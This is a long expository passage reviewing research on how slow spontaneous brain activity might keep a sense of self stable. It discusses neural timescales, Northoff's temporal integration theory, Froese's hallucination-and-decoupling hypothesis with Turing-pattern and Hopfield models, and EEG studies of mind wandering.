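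*Selective control of prefrontal neural timescales by parietal cortex* (Soyuhos, Zirnsak and colleagues, 2026) reports recordings from 380 single neurons or small clusters of neurons in two monkeys, in a part of the frontal cortex that helps direct the eyes. The timescales fell into two groups, with averages of about 27 and 103 milliseconds. When an object appeared, the fast neurons responded more strongly in the first fifth of a second. The slow neurons were better at signalling, over a longer period, which object stood out from the others. This gives some support to the model in which slow activity reacts less to brief events, although the difference between the groups was modest.

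Soyuhos and colleagues then cooled part of the monkeys' parietal cortex, which normally sends signals to this frontal area, until it stopped working. The timescales of the frontal neurons became longer, especially those of the fast neurons, so "intrinsic" timescales depend partly on input from other regions. During the cooling, the frontal neurons were also worse at signalling which object stood out, and the slow neurons were affected most. This is the most direct evidence of something causing timescales to change, but the experiment was about visual attention, not the self.

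### Scale-free activity

A single timescale leaves out much of what the brain does, because slow and fast changes occur together. Researchers separate them by calculating how much power, or strength of fluctuation, the signal has at each frequency. In spontaneous activity, power falls steadily as frequency rises, roughly according to

*P*(*f*) ∝ 1/*f*^β.

Doubling the frequency halves the power if the exponent β is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if β is 2. In completely random noise, β is 0 and all frequencies are equally strong. The larger the exponent, the more slow changes dominate. Neuroscientists call the activity scale-free because, within limits, the same relation holds whichever range of frequencies they examine. Scalabrini (2019) explains that the past has more influence on what happens next in a signal with strong long-range correlations, and links such signals to higher glucose use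 in the brain.

Recordings from two large groups suggest that the exponent hardly changes when a person starts a task, whereas rhythms at particular frequencies change readily. A theory of the stable self needs a feature of brain activity that holds steady in this way, but stability alone doesn't show that the exponent has anything to do with the self.

The exponent and the autocorrelation window are closely related. Kolvoort, Wainio-Theberge and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal integration as "common currency" of brain and self*, point out that a mathematical theorem connects the power at each frequency with the correlations over time, so the two measures are equivalent in an ideal scale-free signal. Real recordings also contain regular rhythms and noise, which may affect the measures differently. Even so, finding the same result with both measures is closer to one piece of evidence than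 to two.

### Slow brains and steady selves

If slow activity stabilises the self, people whose spontaneous activity is slower should differ in how they experience themselves. *The temporal structure of resting-state brain activity in the medial prefrontal cortex* measured the scale-free exponent in two midline regions in 47 healthy people, using functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which follows changes in blood oxygen, and compared it with their scores on a self-consciousness questionnaire. People with a larger exponent in the medial prefrontal cortex tended to score higher for private self-consciousness, the tendency to attend to one's own thoughts and feelings. Kolvoort and colleagues cite an electroencephalography (EEG) experiment, which recorded voltages from the scalp and found similar associations for both the exponent and the autocorrelation window.

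Private self-consciousness is a poor measure of stability, however, because a person who is unsure who she is may constantly examine her feelings for that reason. Sugimura, Iwasa and colleagues (2021) make this distinction in *Association between long-range temporal correlations in intrinsic EEG activity and subjective sense* and use a more suitable questionnaire, which scores identity synthesis and identity confusion separately. Identity synthesis is the feeling that one's self is continuous and consistent and that one knows where one is going, while identity confusion is the feeling of being changeable, fragmented and unable to keep to important decisions. The two scores are related, but a person can be high on both.

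Sugimura and colleagues recorded the EEG of students in Japan for five minutes with their eyes closed, and 68 of them provided usable data. They examined slow changes in the strength of the alpha rhythm, a rhythm of about ten cycles per second, at one electrode near the front of the head. To measure long-range correlations, they calculated how quickly the fluctuations grew when they looked at longer stretches of the recording. If *F*(*n*) is the typical size of the fluctuations over *n* seconds, then

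*F*(*n*) ∝ *n*^α.

α is 0.5 for a signal without long-range correlations and approaches 1 as the correlations become stronger. The average α was 0.73. At that value, fluctuations over 16 seconds are about 4.6 times as large as those over 2 seconds, compared with 2.8 times for a signal without long-range correlations. Scrambled versions of the recordings averaged 0.60, so the method alone did not produce the result.

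Students with stronger long-range correlations reported less identity confusion. The association was −0.27, which corresponds to about 7 per cent of the differences between people, and it hardly changed when the researchers controlled for depression. But its confidence interval extended to −0.02, so the true association could be close to zero. The score for identity synthesis, which comes closest to what we mean by a stable self, showed no reliable association with long-range correlations (−0.08). Sugimura and colleagues found stronger associations in other rhythms at other electrodes (0.34 with synthesis and −0.33 with confusion). Because they selected these as the strongest of many, the figures probably overstate the real associations, and the researchers present them only as descriptions of their sample.

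Kolvoort and colleagues studied judgements instead of questionnaires. Their 31 participants, who were about 20 years old on average, first looked at a cross for seven minutes while their EEG was recorded. They then learned to pair three shapes with the words "you", "friend" and "stranger", so a circle might stand for the participant. In each trial, a shape and a word each appeared for a tenth of a second, and the participant had a second and a half to judge whether they belonged together. The word appeared either with the shape or 40, 120 or 700 milliseconds after the shape disappeared. When there was a delay, the participant had to hold the shape in mind.

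When the shape and word matched, people were faster and more accurate if the shape stood for themselves. This advantage did not grow reliably with the delay. The advantage in accuracy increased with longer delays in 14 people and decreased in 17, but it tended to increase in people with larger exponents and longer autocorrelation windows at rest. Kolvoort and colleagues conclude that the way the brain combines information over time serves as a template for how the self does so. Participants with better working memory did not have a larger advantage for their own shape, so working memory probably does not fully explain the effect. However, each person's trend came from a line fitted to only four values, and the longest delay was less than a second.

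Other researchers have tested whether timescales change when people process something related to themselves. Smith, Wolff and colleagues, in *Temporal continuity of self*, compared tasks about the self with other tasks and concluded that long autocorrelation windows help to make processing specific to the self. Scalabrini and colleagues studied the right insula, which responds both to signals from inside the body and in tasks about one's own appearance or character. They recorded EEG from 24 people who watched their own face turn gradually into a stranger's, or a famous face turn into an unknown one. The right insula had a longer window than the left insula and several other regions involved in the self. The researchers suggest that it holds together the bodily and mental parts of the self. Their analysis combined the face conditions, so it doesn't show whether seeing one's own face lengthened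 the window.

These results make it likely that slow spontaneous activity is somehow connected to how people think about themselves. Only Sugimura and colleagues asked people directly about feeling continuous, and their clearest result was about confusion. A correlation of that size leaves room for many other influences, and none of these experiments changed the timescales to see whether the sense of self changed too.

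### Matching, integration and differentiation

Northoff and colleagues combine such findings in a theory of how the brain relates passing events to a lasting self. They assume that spontaneous activity contains a long-lasting representation of the self. They then propose a three-step explanation of how something external, such as a song on the kitchen radio, can come to feel connected with the listener while she still hears it as coming from outside her.

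In **temporal matching**, spontaneous brain activity adjusts to the timing of external events, such as a song. In one fMRI experiment, stimuli that came 52 to 60 seconds apart produced a peak in brain activity at the corresponding frequency, while the activity's scale-free pattern remained. We should expect such a peak from any system that responds to each stimulus, so it doesn't show that the self is involved. Northoff and colleagues propose that events feel more self-related when their timing resembles that of a person's own spontaneous activity, and that people with larger power-law exponents relate more events to themselves. They acknowledge that direct evidence for this role of scale-free activity is limited.

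**Temporal integration** combines the song with the longer-lasting activity that represents the self. Regions with short timescales can follow single notes or words, while those with longer timescales, such as the default mode network, can connect a whole sentence or paragraph. Measured differences between regions support this step, as do associations between long timescales and the self. It is still an inference that long timescales add information about the self to the song. Northoff and colleagues also suggest that alpha rhythms help keep the timescales long, but nobody has tested this.

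**Temporal differentiation** makes the song stand out against this background. For about half a second to a second after a stimulus, the brain's activity becomes less variable. It also tends to become less complex, meaning that fewer distinct patterns are needed to rebuild the recording. Experiments often find that a brain that is more variable before a stimulus is less variable after it. The opposite would be expected if the stimulus simply added its effect to ongoing activity, so this finding suggests that the stimulus temporarily suppresses part of the spontaneous activity. On the theory, this suppression lets the song come to the foreground while the representation of the self recedes, and it should be stronger for self-related events. Northoff and colleagues say that there is no direct evidence yet linking the degree of self-relatedness to this interaction between stimulus and spontaneous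 activity.

The theory is an attractive answer to the question of 2013 because it describes a background that briefly gives way to an event and then returns, which could in principle explain both continuity and recovery after absorption. But it assumes much of what it needs to explain. The evidence that spontaneous activity contains a representation of the self is mainly correlations with questionnaires and the overlap in the default mode network. Those findings would look much the same if spontaneous activity only affected how people attend to themselves.

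The theory is also less helpful about the boundary with other people, because something can be closely related to a person without being part of her. The voice of the cook's mother on the telephone would probably count as strongly self-related, but the cook doesn't mistake it for her own. To explain why, the theory needs something like the predictions that distinguish a person's own touch from someone else's.

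In *Project for a Spatiotemporal Neuroscience*, Northoff and Scalabrini (2021) argue more broadly that the brain and the mind share the same organisation in time and space, which they call a "common currency". On this view, a continuous self corresponds to continuous brain activity. This resemblance could help researchers decide what to measure, but it doesn't explain how the self stays continuous. A representation doesn't need the properties of what it represents. For example, a thought about a mountain isn't heavy. The brain could therefore represent a lasting self with brief bursts of activity, and slow activity need not represent anything lasting.

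### How timescales develop

If timescales help to stabilise the self, they should be fairly stable in adults. Shafiei, Bagautdinova and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic timescale develops hierarchically from sensorimotor to association cortex in youth*, compared people of different ages, from 8 to 22, in two groups of 565 and 729. They used resting fMRI scans to calculate how strongly each brain region's activity correlated with itself at increasing delays, then added up the positive values, so regions whose activity persisted for longer scored higher.

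In both groups, timescales were generally longer in the association cortex, which combines information from many sources, than in the regions that deal directly with movement and the senses. They were also longer in older participants. Age accounted for about 5 per cent of the differences in average timescale in one group and 4 per cent in the other, after the researchers adjusted for sex and head movements in the scanner. Most of the increase was in the association cortex, while the sensory and movement regions changed little. Among 973 adults aged 22 to 37, the timescales appeared to have stabilised.

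Shafiei and colleagues attribute differences between regions partly to their wiring. Activity can outlast the input that started it where neurons excite one another in loops, but it fades sooner in circuits that mainly pass signals forward. This wiring may change most in the association cortex as people grow up.

These results don't show how the sense of self changes in adolescence, when many people work out who they are. Shafiei and colleagues did not measure the sense of self, and they compared different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up. The direction of the change also depends on the method, since earlier work with electrical recordings found that timescales become shorter with age. A longer timescale probably doesn't mean a steadier self, because newborn babies seem to have generally longer timescales than adults but are unlikely to have a steadier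 sense of self.

### Slow activity without a steady self

Another difficulty for a simple link between slowness and stability is that long-range correlations occur in many things that have no self, including the yearly floods of the Nile. In the brain, they are also associated with conditions that have little to do with feeling like the same person. Colombo, Wei and colleagues (2016), in *More Severe Insomnia Complaints in People with Stronger Long-Range Temporal Correlations*, linked them to poor sleep. Gärtner, Irrmischer and colleagues (2017), in *Aberrant Long-Range Temporal Correlations in Depression Are Attenuated after Psychological Treatment*, found that the correlations were abnormal in depression and became less so after therapy. The correlations could be related to identity confusion through any such condition, though Sugimura and colleagues did account for depression.

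Sleep loss could provide a better test. Meisel, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Decline of long-range temporal correlations in the human brain during sustained wakefulness*, kept people awake for 40 hours and found that the correlations weakened over time. If these correlations maintain a stable sense of self, people kept awake should feel less and less continuous with their past selves, and those with the largest decline should be affected most. Researchers could test this by asking them. Tiredness changes much else too, so a positive result would be hard to interpret, but finding no change would count against the theory.

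A more basic problem is that these timescales are so short. If the window is 0.06 seconds and the correlation keeps halving at the same rate, almost nothing of a region's present state would remain after one second. Scale-free activity fades more slowly, and fMRI picks up changes over many seconds, but the longest period Sugimura and colleagues examined was 16 seconds. Northoff and colleagues suppose that the self-representation extends over long periods of a person's life, and activity within a window of seconds cannot sustain it for that long.

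Something else has to restore the same kind of activity every morning, most plausibly the connections between the brain's neurons. Connections played a similar part in Aguilera and colleagues' robot. If so, the stability of spontaneous activity comes from these connections. Spontaneous activity could still be important, for example by keeping a person's usual way of thinking going through a distracting conversation, but it would not explain why she is the same person after a night's sleep.

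It is also uncertain how much of this activity originates in the brain itself. "Rest" in these experiments means that participants have no task, and in several of them participants kept their eyes open and looked at a cross. People in a scanner still feel the bed and hear the machine, and their brains keep responding to their heartbeats. Breathing and the pulse also alter the blood flow that fMRI depends on. Researchers have to filter the recordings to remove these direct effects on the signal, but filtering removes only some of them and can't remove the body's influence on the neurons themselves. The slow background could therefore come partly from the regulation of the body, as Thomas Fuchs would expect. The brain's own activity and the regulation of the body may be parts of the same loop.

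Spontaneous activity also changes as an animal develops. In the ferrets, it changed between the time they first opened their eyes and adulthood, and their neurons' responses came to correspond more closely to what they saw. In people, the association cortex keeps changing through years of school, family life and friendships, although Shafiei and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effects of experience from those of growth. Northoff and colleagues describe the lasting self as partly a product of an organism's past events and surroundings. If they are right, the activity that keeps a person's sense of self stable during a conversation was partly shaped by thousands of earlier conversations. Someone who places the self in the brain can accept this, because past interactions could have shaped the brain without being needed to maintain the self now. An enactive theorist would reply that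 the brain still depends on such interactions, as Egbert and Barandiaran's path across a meadow depends on regular use.

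## Models in which brain activity detaches from the senses

When Froese and colleagues pointed to the brain's own activity in 2013, they were most interested in activity that could temporarily free a person from her current interactions. For this idea they cited a paper on prehistoric art, *Turing instabilities in biology, culture, and consciousness* (Froese, Woodward and Ikegami, 2013). In it, Froese, Woodward and Ikegami try to explain why people in many early cultures made the same kinds of geometric pattern, partly by proposing how the visual cortex can detach from what the eyes see.

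### Patterns that start in the visual cortex

About 73,000 years ago, people in what is now South Africa engraved abstract patterns on pieces of ochre. Ice-age Europeans later left similar designs on cave walls, including dots, spirals and cross-hatching. *Caves, drugs and art* (Freiberger, 2013) explains why some researchers connect these designs with hallucinations. In the 1920s, the psychologist Heinrich Klüver experimented with peyote, a cactus that contains the drug mescaline, and sorted the shapes people see under its influence into four types: tunnels and funnels, spirals, lattices such as honeycombs, and cobwebs.

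These shapes probably reflect the wiring of the primary visual cortex, or V1, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Models of V1 are based on an idea from Alan Turing, who showed how two chemicals that react and spread through an embryo could turn an even mixture into spots or stripes. In these models, excitatory and inhibitory neurons take the place of the chemicals. If excitation acts mainly on close neighbours and inhibition reaches further, a patch of activity strengthens itself and suppresses its surroundings.

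Let *a*(*x*, *t*) be the difference between the activity at position *x* and an even resting level. While this difference is small, it changes according to

∂*a*/∂*t* = −*a* + μ ∫ *w*(*x* − *y*) *a*(*y*) d*y*.

The term −*a* makes any disturbance fade. The function *w* describes the connections, positive at short distances and negative at longer ones, and the gain μ is how strongly neurons respond to the input they receive. To find out whether a pattern can form, we add a faint ripple to the even activity, with crests at regular intervals. The connections return the same ripple multiplied by a number ŵ(*k*), which depends on the spacing of the crests (a larger *k* means closer crests). The ripple therefore grows or fades at the rate

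λ(*k*) = −1 + μŵ(*k*).

Very wide ripples get little support because the long-range inhibition cancels the excitation. Very fine ones get little because each neuron's close neighbours include both crests and troughs. ŵ is largest at a favoured spacing in between. If ŵ is 0.5 there, a gain of 1.8 makes λ −0.1, and the ripple shrinks to 37 per cent of its size in ten units of time. A gain of 2.2 makes λ +0.1, and the ripple grows to 2.7 times its size over the same period. A ripple whose spacing gives a ŵ of 0.3 still fades at the higher gain. Random fluctuations contain ripples of every spacing, so once the gain passes 2, the favoured one comes to dominate without any image from the eyes. It stops growing when the neurons approach the limits of their activity.

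*Pattern Forming Mechanisms of Color Vision* applies the same mechanism to hallucinated colours, with "near" and "far" describing how similar two colours are instead of how far apart two points are in the cortex. Modelling geometric shapes also requires translating positions in V1 into positions in the visual field. *Reproducing sensory induced hallucinations via neural fields* (2022) describes how this translation turns regular patterns of cortical activity into the tunnels and spirals that Klüver classified.

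In normal sight, signals from the retina have to drive V1 more than its own fluctuations do (*Reproducibility via neural fields of visual illusions induced by localized stimuli*, 2024). A drug that raised the gain could upset this balance. According to Freiberger, the resulting patterns tend to be robust and can persist even when the part of the model that represents the drug changes again.

### From a pattern to a detached view

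Froese, Woodward and Ikegami saw two further consequences of such self-sustaining activity. One, they suggest, is that it could make the hallucinations feel important, because enactive theorists hold that a process that maintains itself has something at stake. Even if a pattern in V1 had an interest in continuing, that interest would not automatically be the person's, just as an epileptic seizure can sustain itself for minutes without benefiting the person having it.

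The other consequence is decoupling. Froese, in *The Ritualised Mind Alteration Hypothesis*, connects it with a problem for embodied and enactive theories. If people are normally absorbed in whatever is in front of them, it is hard to see how they began to use symbols, which can stand for absent things. Someone who sees a mark as a symbol has to step back from her immediate business. Froese proposes that altered states of consciousness first made this possible, and his reasoning has four steps:

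1. A drug or another technique weakens the normal inhibition in the visual cortex, and self-sustaining patterns form there.
2. While they last, the surroundings have less influence on other brain regions.
3. Without a close link between movement and sensation, the person can no longer stay absorbed in what she was doing.
4. The interruption allows a more detached view, in which she and the world appear as separate things.

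For the last two steps, Froese relies on Martin Heidegger's *Being and Time*. Heidegger argued that people who are coping smoothly do not clearly experience themselves as subjects facing objects. A cook whisking a sauce pays little attention to herself or the whisk. If the stove goes out, she notices the stove as a thing that isn't working and herself as someone with a problem. If the trouble continues, she may stop cooking and think about the situation as an observer would.

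Froese doubts that early humans could rely on chance breakdowns for this ability, and he thinks they learned to cause interruptions deliberately. As evidence, he cites the initiation rites of many traditional societies, in which adolescents went through seclusion, taboos, physical hardship and sometimes psychedelic drugs. These practices have little to do with sexual maturity, and Froese suggests that they originally helped young people develop a more stable division between subject and object. As brains and cultures evolved together, children could increasingly learn symbolic practices by imitation, so many societies no longer needed the rites for this purpose.

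This part of the hypothesis comes closest to explaining a steady self, because it describes how a brief interruption could leave a lasting sense of being separate from the world. But the rites also taught initiates their new place in society, and shared hardship could change how they saw themselves without any change in the visual cortex.

Heidegger's example also supports less than Froese needs. When the stove goes out, the cook looks at it more closely, and her senses influence her as much as before. Her case suggests that interruption can lead to reflection, but not that weaker sensory influence does. Froese mentions that some plants cause full delirium, which thoroughly interrupts coping without making people reflective. Some people in sensory isolation report that the boundary between themselves and their surroundings fades. On the other hand, people whose minds wander can reflect on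 themselves without any drug or ritual, so detachment also has more ordinary causes.

### Do the patterns shut out the senses?

The second step does not follow necessarily from the mathematics. Suppose a steady image adds a weak ripple of input at the favoured spacing. Below the threshold, the response settles at the size of the input divided by the rate at which ripples fade. The response is twice the input at a gain of 1 and ten times the input at a gain of 1.8. A cortex close to making its own patterns is therefore unusually sensitive to similar patterns from outside. It could become largely independent of the eyes only beyond the threshold, after its own pattern had grown too strong for ordinary input to shift.

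Flickering light also produces geometric hallucinations, although it is a strong sensory stimulus. *A Model for the Origin and Properties of Flicker-Induced Geometric Phosphenes* cites experiments in which people saw patterns at 10 to 40 flashes per second and were most sensitive at 15 to 20. Żełabowski, Wieczorek and Hamed (2026), in *Stroboscopic light stimulation as a controllable probe of the psilocybin state*, review brain scans taken during flicker that showed stronger connectivity between early visual areas and the part of the thalamus that relays signals from the eyes. Seeing such patterns therefore does not prove that the senses have lost their influence.

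A featureless field of light has a different effect on the brain. Researchers can create one by fastening halves of ping-pong balls over people's open eyes and lighting them evenly. After a long exposure, some people see shapes or whole scenes. *Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld* reports lower connectivity between the thalamus and V1 under these conditions than at rest. This is good evidence that hallucinations and weaker sensory influence can occur together. But in Froese's explanation the patterns themselves weaken the influence of the senses, whereas here the researchers had already removed nearly everything there was to see.

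Results with psychedelic drugs are mixed. Żełabowski and colleagues cite evidence that psilocybin, found in some hallucinogenic mushrooms, reduces one of the brain's electrical responses to images. Another drug that acts on the same receptor made neurons in mouse V1 respond less strongly to what the mice saw. Both findings fit the second step. But after people took the drug DMT, waves of brain activity travelling from sensory areas became stronger and those travelling towards them became weaker, which suggests that sensory signals gained influence. An analysis of 20 people who had taken psilocybin did not support such a shift. Participants in these last two experiments were resting with their eyes closed, so the results provide little evidence about what happens when someone is looking at the world.

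Żełabowski and colleagues report that LSD intensifies people's emotional response to music, so a person who sees patterns everywhere may still be very open to what she hears. They propose an experiment that would give people psilocybin or a placebo, combine each with rhythmic flicker, irregular flicker or no flicker, and mainly measure how much people's visual experience changed. If the researchers also recorded how well other brain regions followed the light and asked participants how detached they felt, they could test Froese's second and fourth steps together.

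### Objections about art and objections about decoupling

Most of the published criticism concerns prehistoric art. Hodgson (2014), in *Commentary on Turing instabilities and symbolic material culture*, accepts that these instabilities help to explain geometric hallucinations. But he thinks the normal visual cortex and regular work with everyday materials are enough to explain geometric art. Froese replies that other animals' visual systems respond to such patterns too, so this visual response cannot explain why humans began to make art. This shows that Hodgson's account is incomplete, but not that an altered state is the missing part. If Hodgson is right, early art is no evidence that its makers had detached from their surroundings, but brain activity could still detach in this way.

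David Lewis-Williams, an archaeologist who has long argued that hallucinations inspired cave art, also wrote a commentary. As Froese describes his view, the painters already had minds much like ours, and altered states only supplied images, which the painters chose among according to their society's customs. Froese thinks altered states also helped to create the reflective mind. If they had supplied only images, he replies, Hodgson would be right to wonder whether they were necessary. The dispute is about where the human capacity for detachment came from, and settling it wouldn't show whether a pattern in V1 can weaken the influence of the senses today.

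Helvenston (2015), in *Psilocybin-containing mushrooms, Upper Palaeolithic rock art and the neuropsychological model*, criticises Froese and his co-authors for relying on an older theory by Lewis-Williams and Thomas Dowson. In that theory, a person in a trance sees geometric shapes first, then a mixture of shapes and recognisable figures, and then figures alone. Helvenston argues that only mescaline, psilocybin and LSD produce this sequence, and that nobody has found evidence of them in Europe from the time of the cave paintings. She also considers the experiments on sensory deprivation too small to help. In one from 1954, only three of the 14 students interviewed reported anything like the sequence.

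Froese replies that Lewis-Williams never required a fixed sequence and that other drugs and sensory deprivation can produce a similar sequence. He cites genetic evidence that fungi containing psilocybin evolved in Europe 10 to 20 million years ago. He also corrects Helvenston's statement that nobody in a 2004 blindfolding experiment saw animals, since one participant reported a butterfly, an otter and lions. His replies make it more plausible that ice-age Europeans could have had such hallucinations, but they are not evidence that anyone painted what they hallucinated.

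Helvenston explicitly sets the Turing patterns aside, but another of her points is a serious problem for decoupling. The blindfolded participants carried on with their daily activities while they hallucinated. People with Charles Bonnet syndrome, who hallucinate after losing some or all of their sight, can see geometric patterns and still think as critically as usual. *Pattern Forming Mechanisms of Color Vision* (2023) cites a brain-imaging study of hallucinating blind patients that traced their hallucinations to spontaneous activity in an overexcitable visual cortex. These conditions are close to those in the model, but the expected loss of absorption does not occur.

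Froese agrees that a hallucination differs from an altered state. He points out that one blindfolded participant's visions developed "much as in a dream", and that most people in another deprivation study had unusually vivid mental images. But vivid images differ from a detached view of oneself. Self-generated visual activity is evidently not enough to interrupt coping, so Froese's third step requires a further change in the brain.

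### Networks that improve after disruption

Froese also suspected that altered states have lasting benefits. Woodward, Froese and Ikegami (2014), in *Neural coordination can be enhanced by occasional interruption of normal firing patterns*, explored this with a model based on the Hopfield network, in which every neuron connects to every other with the same strength in both directions. Each neuron has a state *s* between 0 and 1, and each connection has a weight *w* between −1 and 1. A positive weight favours two neurons being active together, and a negative weight opposes it. The network's energy measures how well its activity satisfies all these demands:

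*E* = −Σᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ.

Lower energy means that the network's activity better satisfies the constraints set by its weights. The sum counts each pair twice, so two fully active neurons with a weight of 0.8 between them contribute −1.6, while a weight of −0.5 contributes +1. As the neurons respond to one another, the energy falls until the network reaches a stable state, called an attractor. Most attractors satisfy some constraints at the expense of others, and a very different pattern of activity would satisfy more of them.

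Richard Watson and colleagues had found in 2011 that a network could escape these compromises through repeated disruption. They set its activity to a random state, let it settle, and then slightly strengthened the connections between neurons that were active together:

*w*ᵢⱼ(*t* + 1) = *w*ᵢⱼ(*t*) + δ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ.

The learning rate δ has to be small, or the network will get stuck on the first mediocre solutions it finds. Better attractors tend to draw the network in from more starting points, so it visits and strengthens them more often. Because attractors share parts, strengthening one can also make another easier to reach, even if the network has never visited it. *On the use of associative memory in Hopfield networks* (2023) explains that this process is appealing for biology because the system improves without any signal indicating whether it was right.

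Woodward and colleagues tested whether the process also works with neurons that communicate through brief spikes, as real ones do. Each neuron had a window of 10 milliseconds in which to fire. A spike at the start of the window counted as a state of 1 and a spike at the end as 0. The researchers always calculated the energy with the original weights, so that learning could not make the result look better merely by changing the demands. In an example with 36 neurons and a learning rate of 0.004, the network reached the same low-energy state from every starting point after about 800 disruptions. They found similar improvements in networks of other sizes:

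| Neurons | Average energy before learning | Average energy after learning |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | −1.17 | −7.38 |
| 23 | −8.19 | −28.35 |
| 37 | −23.10 | −56.77 |

Woodward and colleagues describe the results for 37 neurons as coming from 100 different networks, but the final energy did not vary. Different random weights should lead to different final energies, so the results more likely come from 100 starts of a single network. They do report the same effect with other sets of weights.

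The process works less well with more realistic wiring. *The distribution of inhibitory neurons in the C. elegans connectome facilitates self-optimization* (2020) applied 1,000 disruptions to a model of a small worm's nervous system. Coordination improved, and more so with the worm's actual arrangement of inhibitory connections than with an arbitrary one. But the gain was smaller than in earlier models, and it increased when the researchers connected every neuron to every other, which does not happen in real brains.

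Woodward and colleagues suggest that sleep or rituals could provide the disruptions in people. They cite evidence that psilocybin makes brain activity less synchronised and more disordered. A later comparison, which Żełabowski and colleagues review, found that ketamine and LSD reliably increased the diversity of brain signals, but no single measure showed a reliable increase under psilocybin. The model also scrambles the network's activity completely, and no ritual does that to a living brain. Froese has also applied the idea to a simulated group of rulers in the ancient Mexican city of Teotihuacan. In the simulation, periodic rituals that interrupted everyone's usual behaviour improved coordination, even though each ruler acted selfishly. The mechanism therefore seems to be very general and need not involve a mind.

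Froese presents the two models as parts of one hypothesis, but they support different claims. The hypothesis uses the patterns in V1 to explain detachment during an interruption, and that model includes no learning that could last beyond the interruption. The self-optimising network explains better coordination afterwards, but it has no senses to detach from. A person could therefore detach for a moment without any later effect, or benefit from a disruption without reflecting during it. *Modeling the hallucinatory effects of classical psychedelics* comes closer to combining detachment with learning. Its network alternates between "waking" phases, driven by the senses, and "dreaming" phases, driven from within, and it adjusts its connections in both.

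Neither of Froese's models measures a sense of self, but the self-optimising network illustrates one thing that recovery requires. Its connections preserve a state to which it returns after any disruption. However, the network loses its alternative states in the process, so it ends in the same state wherever it starts. A person who returned to the same brain activity after every interruption could not respond differently to a friend and to a fire. For her sense of self to recover in a useful way, some features of her brain activity would have to return while the rest could still change.

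## Mind wandering, sleep and dreaming

People detach from their surroundings every day without drugs or rituals. A cook stirring a sauce starts thinking about tomorrow's train, and a few hours later she is asleep. If temporary decoupling helps keep the self stable, as Froese and colleagues suggested in 2013, these ordinary cases should show how. Sleep detaches people far more than daydreaming, so comparing the two also shows whether more decoupling makes the self more stable.

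### How often minds wander

Mind wandering usually means thinking about something other than the current task or surroundings. Researchers measure how common it is by interrupting people and asking what was on their minds just before, a method called experience sampling. In *The brief mind wandering three-factor scale (BMW-3)*, a phone app did this six times a day for a week. Participants were thinking about something other than their current task 33.6 per cent of the time on average. Most estimates for waking life lie between 30 and 50 per cent.

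Estimates of how often people's minds wander depend heavily on how the question is asked. *How pervasive is mind wandering, really?* (2018) reports estimates from about 60 per cent down to 10 per cent, depending on which answers people could choose and what they were assumed to mean by being "off task". A cook who plans the dessert while stirring the sauce could reasonably report being on task or off task.

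### Weaker responses to the world

Many psychologists think that off-task thought involves decoupling, meaning that the surroundings influence the brain less while it lasts. *Reconceptualizing mind wandering from a switching perspective* describes this view, the decoupling hypothesis, which holds that the brain processes outside events less fully so that they do not interrupt the current train of thought. The main evidence comes from EEG. About 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, the scalp voltage normally shows a peak that reflects how much attention the stimulus receives, and this peak is smaller when people say their minds were wandering. According to the review *Cognitive Processing and EEG Complexity*, earlier responses also shrink, so the change seems to begin with basic sensory processing.

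Long, Northoff and Fu (2025), in *Task difficulty modulates the effect of mind wandering on phase dynamics*, looked at timing instead of size. When a word appears on a screen, it tends to reset the brain's slow rhythms to the same point in their cycle. If φₙ is the phase of a rhythm at a given moment in trial *n*, the consistency of the phase over *N* trials is

coherence = |Σₙ e^(iφₙ)| / *N*.

Each trial contributes an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of its phase, and the coherence is the length of the average arrow. It is 1 if the rhythm is at the same point in its cycle on every trial and close to 0 if the phases are scattered. Two trials a quarter of a cycle apart have a coherence of 0.71.

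Long and colleagues ran four experiments with 28 or 29 people in each. In one, participants pressed a button for every word that did not name an animal, and after each block of trials they reported whether they had been on task. When their minds had been wandering, coherence was lower for common words, which are easy to classify, but not reliably different for rare words. In another experiment, right-handed people released a key with one finger. Mind wandering reduced coherence over the front part of the brain's movement areas around the moment of release for the right hand, but not for the clumsier left hand. Mind wandering therefore seems to loosen the brain's control of movement as well as its response to the senses, at least in easy tasks. Reaction times were also more variable during mind wandering in all four experiments.

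Long and colleagues conclude that a hard task leaves too few mental resources for mind wandering to disturb the brain's timing. The evidence for this difference between easy and hard tasks is fairly weak. In the three experiments that found it, the results were only just statistically significant (*p* between 0.037 and 0.049), and over a neighbouring area mind wandering reduced coherence for easy and hard movements alike. In the experiments that compared the two hands or the two kinds of word, people reported wandering about as often in the hard condition as in the easy one. If Long and colleagues are right, a person could think about her own concerns during a hard task while parts of her brain kept time with the outside world, so thinking about herself would not require her to decouple from it.

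Other results are also mixed. *Effects of task context on EEG correlates of mind-wandering* found only partial support for decoupling across different tasks. In *Oscillations of the Wandering Mind*, young adults' brains followed a flickering stimulus less steadily before they reported mind wandering, but older adults' brains showed no such drop. The young adults' average response to the flicker was larger at those times, the opposite of what the researchers expected. If people needed this kind of decoupling to keep a stable self, older adults should have less stable selves, which seems unlikely.

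Part of the inconsistency may come from the method. Researchers usually ask participants only occasionally whether their minds are wandering, then average brain activity over several trials before each answer. *Temporal kinetics of brain state effects on visual perception* found that people often shift from an attentive to an inattentive state within two seconds, so these averages probably mix the two states and hide some of the difference between them.

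When people's minds wander during reading, much of their contact with the world can continue. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, combined 16 datasets and compared 11 measures of eye movement. Only two differed reliably from attentive reading: readers whose minds were wandering skipped more words and looked fewer times at each word. The other nine, including blinking and the length of eye movements, showed no reliable difference, although some were measured in only a handful of datasets. A distracted reader's eyes keep moving along the lines, and what she sees still changes with every movement, so the sensorimotor loop continues even though she takes in less of what the text means.

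These experiments reveal little about social contact, because participants responded to screens and texts rather than to a partner, and so never had to hide a lapse of attention from a friend who was talking.

### What people think about when their minds wander

Baird, Smallwood and Schooler (2011), in *Back to the future*, had 47 people watch digits appear on a screen and respond only to the green ones. The task stopped 20 times so that they could type what they had been thinking, and four judges sorted the answers. Of the off-task thoughts, 48 per cent were about the future, 29 per cent about the present and 12 per cent about the past. The judges counted 66 per cent of off-task thoughts as related to the self, compared with 46 per cent of thoughts about the task. About a quarter of off-task thoughts mentioned a specific goal, but hardly any on-task thoughts did.

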